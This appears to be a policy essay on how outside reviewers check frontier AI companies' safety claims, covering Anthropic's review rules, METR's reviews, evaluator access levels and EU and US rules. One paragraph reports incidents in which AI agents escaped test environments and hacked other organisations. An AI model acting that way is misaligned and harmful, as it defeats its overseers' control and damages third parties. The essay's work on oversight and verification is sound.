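Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, allows redactions for reasons including legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. It must also share the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

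The policy describes external review as an experiment that Anthropic will work towards making routine. Anthropic must get a full review only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decides on redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar".

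The first condition also fails to require a review when outsiders most need one to check a safety claim, which is when Anthropic relies on private evidence to say that a model is below the threshold. The policy makes a review compulsory only after Anthropic has decided that the model is above the threshold, so wrongly deciding that it is below also removes the obligation to have anyone check.

The Trust can correct for this by requesting a review of any risk report, a power it has had since April 2026. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and neither the organisation nor the people conducting the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be related to, romantically involved with, or living with anyone at the company. The policy also advises against teams whose revenue,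 reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

In a full review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. These terms are good, but Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, in which case nobody outside the company might see the whole argument.

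### The reviews of the August 2026 report

The Trust had not asked for a review when Anthropic published its August report. thezvi thought the Trust should at the very least ask for one next time. METR reviewed two of the report's main sections anyway, under very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. The only private evidence they saw was the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

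METR's review of the section on automated research, published in November, drew on far more private evidence, because METR was also assessing Anthropic's pace. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted the pace assessment extensively, and said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

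That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what had sped up Anthropic's research would help any competitor that wanted to do the same. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its account of the facts.

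The lightweight review had no redactions, probably because the reviewers had seen little worth redacting. Readers who judge reviews by how little is redacted will tend to prefer the ones in which the reviewers learned least.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out new terms. Six METR staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

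Other reviewers have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

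### How much a reviewer needs to see

The word "reviewed" can describe anything from a week of asking a model questions to months inside the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* so that readers can tell such reviews apart. Each level combines a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

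Evaluators with the lowest level of access, called "black-box" access, can send the model questions and read its answers. They receive only basic information, such as a list of safeguards or yes-or-no statements about the company's own tests. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

At the middle level, evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see some of its internal calculations, including the probability it assigned to each possible next word. At the highest level, called "white-box" access, they can see all its internal calculations and full reports of the company's tests.

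Access to probabilities is especially useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of five tokens, and the model gives each the probability 0.2 when it follows the ones before it. The model will produce the whole answer with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,100 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions might make 1,000 attempts and never see it, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate without waiting for the answer to appear. (This works only if the evaluator knows which answer to look for, and there may be thousands of ways to word the same dangerous advice.)

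More access also creates more risk. Charnock and colleagues note that the same probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that a leak of what evaluators learn about its safeguards would help attackers. They think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts to what each evaluator needs and recording everything evaluators do.

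Outside evaluators also need enough time to test a model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but two outside organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time mostly have to reuse existing tests and scaffolds, so their failure to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

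There is good evidence that deeper access helps evaluators find more. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal workings exposed harmful abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. The case for dividing access into exactly these three levels is weaker because it rests on existing literature and discussions with experts.

Access levels describe what a company offers, but not how sure a reviewer can be that the company is telling the truth. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies, proposed four levels of assurance to describe this. They range from audits of limited length to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review would probably rank low on such a scale, because METR had to take many of Anthropic's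 answers on trust. A review at that level can reasonably support a claim when other evidence also supports it, but it is a poor basis for a claim on which many lives depend.

### Testing a model without revealing either side's secrets

A secure enclave can keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions secret. It is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. In the example of the 100 programs with planted flaws, a test could work like this:

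1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the model, marks its answers and releases only the total score.
2. The enclave certifies that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the model and its private scaffold in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends in the 100 programs and the marking scheme.
4. The enclave releases the score of 62 and deletes everything else.

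A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the test itself, and produces a proof that a model with that hash gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the developer later proves that the model it sells has the same hash, outsiders also know that the released version is the one it tested, which wasn't the case with OpenAI's o3.

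Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate. Existing enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

Even a perfect system of this kind could confirm only the score, not whether the test was good. It also couldn't check evidence that isn't a computation. For example, Anthropic's researchers said in interviews that AI had contributed little to Mythos Preview, and somebody has to talk to them and decide whether to believe them.

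### Whether reviewers can afford to disagree

Critics of confidential review argue that reviewers depend on the companies they review. A reviewer who refuses a company's money still needs its permission to see the private evidence. Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas AI companies choose their reviewers. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

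METR's record is some evidence against the objection. It found the argument in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether the July models might have crossed an important threshold. It published the first finding while Anthropic had a veto, and Anthropic later gave it more access. However, outsiders see only the criticisms that METR decided to make.

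Dependence also weakens a reviewer's praise much more than its criticism. Suppose that reviewers approve 95% of sound safety claims. An independent reviewer approves 10% of unsound ones, while a reviewer anxious to keep its access approves 40%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a claim is sound should become about 90% confident if the independent reviewer approves it, but only about 70% confident if the anxious one does. If the anxious reviewer rejects the claim, the reader should be about 92% confident that it is unsound. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever a reviewer is reluctant to criticise. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold therefore deserves more weight than its agreement that the risk was low, unless other evidence supports that agreement.

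Some remedies are easy to adopt. In October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that everyone be open about limits on access and any redactions. Companies could also agree to let a reviewer announce when it has started work and when a company has withdrawn, so that no company could withdraw in secret.

Taking the choice of reviewer away from the company would be harder. The Trust's power to approve reviewers is a step in this direction, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. If a government or an industry body assigned the reviewers, a company could no longer replace a critic with somebody friendlier. The outside body would need enough expertise to choose well, and companies would have to open their systems to people they hadn't picked.

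## Reproducibility requirements in law, official guidance and publishing

Since August 2026, EU law has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to the most advanced AI models and choose the experts who examine a company's private evidence. California and the US government ask for much less, and the most demanding rules for scientific papers are still a proposal.

### What the EU requires

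Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the companies behind the most advanced models. They must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article doesn't mention reproducibility, but the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires it. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the Act.

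Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign. The European Commission (2025) expects them to explain how their own measures meet the law, for example by comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

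Signatories' evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the Code defines in much the same way as the RAND paper on evaluation standards. A company can demonstrate reproducibility through peer review, an independent rerun or the use of public tools. It can also give its data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A test with secret questions and an internal scaffold can therefore meet the requirement even if nobody outside the company and the AI Office can repeat it.

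Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and an explanation of how it elicited and scored them. The signatory can't redact this report unless national security law requires it to. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops a company from showing only its most reassuring transcripts, but five samples may be too few to reveal grading errors. If the grader marked 10% of the answers wrongly, there is a 59% chance that five samples would contain none of the mistakes. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The protection therefore depends on whether its staff use their power to ask for more samples.

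The Code also requires signatories to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, so a low score from a standard scaffold isn't enough if attackers can build a better one. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements, and state the conditions under which their argument would no longer hold.

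The Code specifies only that the margin should be "appropriate", not how wide it should be. One developer might allow for a 1.5-fold gain from better scaffolds and another for the 14-fold gain of Project Naptime, and both could argue that they had complied.

Signatories also need qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could veto METR's early reviews. However, if a company searches early for an evaluator before release, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and doesn't find one, it can go ahead without outside evaluation but must treat its absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

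### When a less advanced method is enough

One clause in the Code is directly relevant to conservative bounds. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories will often need methods from the forefront of the field, but a company can use a simpler method if it is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out".

A conservative bound is therefore legally sufficient in some cases. Suppose a model fails at published, much easier versions of every step of a biological attack, even with the best public tools and thousands of attempts. Its developer could argue that an expensive study with laboratory volunteers is unnecessary, because a better estimate of the model's ability could not change the conclusion. The argument would still have to meet the conditions for replacing a private analysis, such as covering the same model and the same claim.

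The legal support for this is limited. The clause is in a recital, an introductory passage that helps readers interpret the commitments, and the Code is voluntary. The commitment on evaluations calls for "at least state-of-the-art" methods and doesn't repeat the exception. Following the Code also isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A developer that wants to rely on a crude bound would be wise to ask the AI Office first.

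"Conclusively" sets a high standard, too. A run of 300 failures rules out success rates above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but few people would call that conclusive if thousands of attackers might try. The chapter also covers only the most advanced models, which are the least likely to fail easy tests.

The clause will probably be most useful when applied to one risk at a time. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For example, a model built mainly for programming might need the best available hacking tests but fail even simple questions about biology.

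The Code's exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model is more practical. A developer compares its new model with a reference model and shows three things:

- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

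The developer must leave a wide margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If it succeeds, it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, but it must still complete its own risk assessment.

This is an upper bound by comparison. The developer doesn't have to know how capable either model is, as long as the new one is no more capable than one already judged acceptable. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is an obvious example.

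However, the bound is only as reliable as the judgement about the reference model. A model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think it unsafe. Saturated benchmarks could also hide a large difference between the two models.

Small increases might also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and its criteria don't prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one. After ten such steps of one percentage point each, the latest model would score ten points higher than the original. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring comparison with the original reference.

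### A bound on training compute

The AI Act itself uses a crude measure to decide which models need all this scrutiny. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. In an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can find a simple way to estimate this for some large language models:

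operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. For each token of training text, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

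6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25.

With an error of 30% either way, the true figure is between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. Even the lower end is two and a half times the threshold. Private records from the data centre might give a better estimate, but it would still be above the threshold.

A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training text comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The permitted error gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same is true of any model with between about 85 billion and 159 billion parameters.

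Near the threshold, the developer can use records of its hardware instead. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. This is more precise if the records are good, but outsiders can't check it without seeing them. (Many companies also keep the number of parameters and training tokens private, and then even the simple formula is of no use to the public.)

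The formula tends to underestimate training compute for the dense models it was meant for, because it leaves out some computing that the law counts. This makes it conservative for showing that a model is above the threshold, but not for showing that it is below. The largest omission may be the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model produces for use in training. A developer must count this computing, including what was used for text it threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible.

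Suppose 500 billion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens were synthetic, and the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens it generated, so it generated five trillion. If the model used to generate them also had 100 billion parameters, generation would have taken two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^24 in all. Adding that to 9 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25, before counting any later training.

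A developer whose estimate is this close to the threshold should therefore notify the Commission, unless it can show with better records that the total is lower. It can also argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

A training compute total below the threshold isn't good evidence that a model is weak. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, and they don't have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model may be far more capable than its own total suggests.

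### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says informal "technical compliance dialogues" are its first tool of choice and that it reserves these powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

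According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the company's information is insufficient. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical details and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. That is more access than METR has at Anthropic, where its staff can't see the models' design.

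The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This helps with the problem Bucknall and colleagues described, that evaluators reveal their questions when they test a model on the developer's servers. A company can object that an expert lacks independence or the necessary qualifications, but it doesn't choose the expert. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, so the public still has to rely on their judgement.

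It is unclear whether the Commission has enough people to use these powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36, and they have to deal with every advanced model sold in Europe.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

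In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing.

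These cases are about security and risk assessment rather than unreproducible scores, so companies still have no ruling on how reproducible a test must be or what would count as conclusively ruling out a risk.

### Disclosure without reproducibility in the United States

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

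The law doesn't require the results to be reproducible. Companies can redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

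California's SB 53 leaves the choice of method to the developer, which can use a conservative bound if its own framework allows one, but can also use an opaque expert judgement. A company that honestly reports the results of a badly designed test may be in a safer legal position than one that exaggerates the results of a good test.

The model with 400 billion parameters took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. A 30% error in the estimate wouldn't move it across either. But the simple formula leaves out later training, and if the developer did a great deal of it, the true total could be 2.8 times the estimate and reach the Californian threshold of 10^26. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that European law applies than that Californian law doesn't.

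NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks is closer to a scientist's idea of reproducibility. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, document how they ran the test, report statistical uncertainty, share the details and qualify their conclusions. The guidance is voluntary and covers only tests that a computer can run and mark, so it wouldn't apply to a staff survey or a study with laboratory volunteers. Even an evaluator who follows it closely may not know whether a benchmark score justifies releasing a model.

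Federal agencies have had to meet a stricter standard for their own publications since 2002. The Office of Management and Budget's information-quality guidelines require influential scientific or statistical results to be "capable of being substantially reproduced". An independent analyst who applied the same methods to the same data should get similar results, within an acceptable degree of error. The more important the information, the smaller the error an agency should tolerate.

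The guidelines let agencies withhold data when privacy, trade secrets or similar interests outweigh public access, but the agency must then carry out "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. It must always disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. A government laboratory that tested a model with secret questions could, for example, show how much the score changed with different prompts, scaffolds and graders. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the score, but they could see whether the conclusion depended on one convenient choice.

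When agencies analyze risks to health, safety and the environment, they are supposed to adopt or adapt principles that Congress wrote for drinking water. These call for a central estimate of the risk and suitable upper and lower bounds. In the earlier software flaw example, an agency following them would publish its best estimate of the cost, $400,000, along with its lower bound of $100,000. A conservative bound can accompany the best estimate but doesn't replace it.

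The guidelines apply only to information that agencies disseminate, so AI companies don't have to follow them. An agency can also avoid them by publishing nothing. The US government has its own framework for testing advanced models before release, but The Information reported in November 2026 that it was withholding the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the tests met the government's standard for the science it publishes.

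### Reporting standards and British practice

STREAM, the voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how human experts performed. It also asks them to explain how the results led to their conclusion and what results would have overturned it.

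Meeting that last request would fix the problem thezvi found in Anthropic's decision on CB-2, where nobody had said what score would have triggered the threshold. A company could do so in a sentence without revealing any dangerous material. Still, STREAM is a reporting standard, and a report can meet it without giving outsiders what they need to rerun the test. STREAM suits conservative bounds well because developers have to state their assumptions whichever method they use.

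The UK AI Security Institute makes its Inspect software public, but keeps its more sensitive tests private and publishes summaries of the results. Readers therefore have to rely on the institute's competence, much as they rely on METR's. The institute was set up without legal powers to demand access, so it depends on agreements with the companies it tests.

### Narrowing claims that nobody can review

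Under all these rules, a company can usually make a strong claim that the public can't check. Vishwarupe and colleagues, the Oxford researchers who proposed new rules for NeurIPS papers in May 2026, want the strength of a claim to depend on who can review the evidence, and they propose three tiers.

In the public tier, authors release the test questions or suitable proxies, the code, the marking scheme and the exact model versions so that others can rerun the test. They can then make an ordinary scientific claim. In the controlled tier, authors show sensitive material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined. They can then make a strong but qualified claim.

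The restricted tier is for evidence that authors can't share even with confidential reviewers. They must explain why they can't share it and limit their claim to what it can support. They can report the work as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe enough to release.

Suppose a developer writes that its model "cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon", based on a test that nobody outside the company may see. In the restricted tier, it could write only that it had run an internal test and seen no sign of such help. If it let a panel examine the test, it could restore a qualified version of the original claim. It could also publish a safe, much easier proxy test that the model fails. That would move the evidence into the public tier, where a conservative bound is most useful in this scheme.

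Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards, and what remained uncertain. Reviewers could challenge their choice of tier. The rules would cover any paper that reported testing a model for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or launching cyberattacks on its own, whatever the paper concluded. Otherwise, authors might avoid the rules by reporting a score and leaving readers to infer that the model was safe.

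The controlled tier doesn't require publication, so it largely addresses the objection some critics would raise, that the most important tests are too dangerous to release. The restricted tier is harder to accept, because a company with excellent evidence it can't share would have to claim less than it knows. But readers can't distinguish that company from one with poor evidence and the same excuse, so narrowing the claim is fair to readers even if it is unfair to the company.

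Companies could also avoid NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's inability to satisfy even confidential reviewers is itself informative. This reply is only partly convincing, because the safety claims about Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Mythos Preview all appeared in the companies' own documents, which no conference has to approve. The proposal would have more effect if regulators or large customers applied the same tiers to system cards.

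Another objection is that a reproducible test may not reflect how people use the model after release. The Oxford researchers answer that a clear statement of the test's scope at least makes this uncertainty visible. That is true, but their invented example shows how much can remain wrong. In it, a claim that a model is below a threshold for helping with weapons is based on 2,400 questions. The testers gave the model no scaffold and didn't estimate how often the automatic grader made mistakes. A confidential panel could reproduce the score exactly and still have little idea what an attacker with better tools could do, so it would have to be willing to call the evidence inadequate.

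The panel might also leak secrets or be too close to the companies. The proposal would admit only independent academics and staff of government AI institutes, set three-year terms, keep access logs and bar members from reviewing anyone they had worked with in the past five years. These are good rules, but they further shrink a pool of experts that Vishwarupe and colleagues already consider small. Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest METR as a possible host for reviews, although six of its staff now work inside Anthropic's systems.

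The researchers would start with a short checklist for authors in the first year, which requires no secret material, and then try confidential review on at most five papers per conference. Papers would eventually carry a label showing their tier, like the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery gives papers after reviewers have examined their data and code. The checklist is worth adopting even if the panel never meets, because it takes most authors a few minutes and would show readers which safety claims rest on evidence that nobody else has seen.

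| Instrument | Who must comply | What must be reproducible | Who may see the materials | Whether a simpler or conservative method is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models; signing the Code is voluntary | Model evaluations, under the Code | The AI Office and appointed experts; the public gets at most a summary | Yes, if it conclusively rules out the risk, though only a recital provides for this; lightweight comparison for "similarly safe" models |
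| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Nothing | The public, with redactions | The developer chooses its method |
| NIST draft guidance | Nobody; voluntary | Automated benchmark results | Whoever the evaluator shares them with | Not its subject; it recommends qualified conclusions |
| US information-quality guidelines | Federal agencies | Influential results they publish | The public, unless confidentiality outweighs access | Bounds accompany a central estimate of risk |
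| STREAM | Nobody; voluntary | Nothing; it covers reporting | Readers of the developer's report | Yes, if the developer explains it |
| UK AI Security Institute's practice | Nobody; companies cooperate by agreement | No general rule; its testing software is public | The institute, for sensitive tests | No general rule |
| Oxford proposal | Authors of NeurIPS papers, if the conference adopts it | Tests behind safety claims | The public or a confidential panel; otherwise the claim must be narrower | Yes, through a public proxy test |
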